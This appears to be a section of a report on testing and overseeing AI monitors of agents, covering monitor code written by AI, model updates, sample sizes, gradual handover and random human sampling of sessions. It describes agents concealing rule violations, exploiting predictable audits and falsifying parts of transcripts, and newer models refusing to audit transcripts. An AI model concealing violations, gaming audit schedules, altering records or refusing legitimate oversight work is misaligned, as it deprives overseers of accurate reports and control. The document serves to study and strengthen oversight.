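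A harder problem remains if AI systems write and test the monitor's code. Barrett and colleagues describe this as circular, since a developer relies on AI to build and evaluate the safeguards meant to constrain AI. A person who can easily understand a change to the threshold before approving it may still miss a subtle flaw in 5,000 lines of new monitoring code. Planted cases should therefore go through the monitor after every such code change.

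### New versions of the monitor or the agent

An update to either the monitor or the agent can make a previously safe handover unsafe. For example, Hall and Thompson found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, two of Anthropic's newer models, refused to audit the transcripts when given METR's original instructions. Different wording would probably have fixed this, but an organisation that had switched its monitor to one of these models without testing it could have immediately lost its coverage.

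Stored cases are a weaker test after the agent changes, because the new version may make different mistakes or hide them better. Barrett and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment.

A full assessment takes considerable work. Their own review took six people about four months of combined working time and covered one round of comments on one published argument. Google DeepMind had described that argument as valid for immediate successors released within four months.

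Organisations may be unable to collect enough live cases between updates. The earlier calculation required about 300 confirmed harmful cases with no misses to show that a monitor misses at most 1%. If an organisation confirms 100 a month and updates its agent every two months, it will have only 200 when it has to restart the count. If the monitor missed none of those 200, the organisation could show only that it misses at most about 1.5%. Most organisations would have far fewer cases, so they will have to rely on planted cases and reserve live testing for the largest updates.

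Some handovers happen gradually, without a new software version to mark the change. Barrett and colleagues describe how a team may give a model more freedom after each run of good work, until people no longer understand the system well enough to notice problems. This can happen even if the model always does what its developers want. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval. Comparing versions of this list over time would at least show how far the handover has gone.

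### Unpredictable sampling by people

People should read some of the sessions that the monitor passed as well as those it flagged, and the agent should not be able to predict which sessions they will read. A fixed rule, such as checking every database command or every Monday session, would show an agent where to be careful. Choosing sessions at random after they have ended avoids this.

People can't read enough sessions for random sampling to reliably catch rare, severe harm that the monitor misses. If 50 sessions in a million contain serious harm and people read 1,000 at random, there is only about a 5% chance that they will see any of the 50. The random sample is mainly useful for checking the monitor on more common problems. For rare and severe harm, the organisation should read a larger share of the sessions in which an agent had powerful permissions, still choosing at random within that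 group.

Sampling may also change how agents misbehave. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's economic model of an agent that can break a rule and try to hide it. In the model, more frequent audits can deter some violations but encourage the agent to hide the rest more thoroughly. This result is theoretical, and real agents may not weigh risks as the model assumes.

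Concealment could mislead managers. Suppose 100 of a company's sessions contain a violation. The company audits 10% of all sessions and recognises every violation it sees, so it finds 10 and correctly estimates 100. It then doubles its audits to 20%. Violations fall to 60, but half are now so well hidden that an auditor reading the session misses them. The company finds six and estimates 30. The extra audits did reduce violations, but twice as many remain as the company believes.

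Auditors can limit concealment by using records that agents cannot alter. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts in its investigation. Unalterable records have to be kept in a separate system, which adds expense and creates another store of sensitive data to protect.

Even a small sample is slow to read when sessions are long. Random excerpts are quicker to read, but METR's investigators found short passages difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. AI-written summaries would supply that context but would also introduce the summariser's biases. A sensible compromise is to have people read a few complete sessions in the original, use AI help with the rest, and compare what each method finds.

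To make the results more informative, Chan and colleagues propose that a company take randomly selected pieces of AI-generated work and record what review each one received, what defects people later found, how severe they were and how long they took to find. The company could then see whether human-reviewed work contained fewer defects. The comparison would be fair only if the company had chosen at random which work people reviewed, because companies tend to give their riskiest work more human attention. The records would still omit defects that nobody finds.

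Employees may also object to random sampling. OpenAI argues that showing people only suspicious sessions protects everyone else's privacy, and random sampling gives up some of that protection. Removing the employee's messages before anyone reads a session would help, but the reader could not tell whether the employee had asked for what the agent did.
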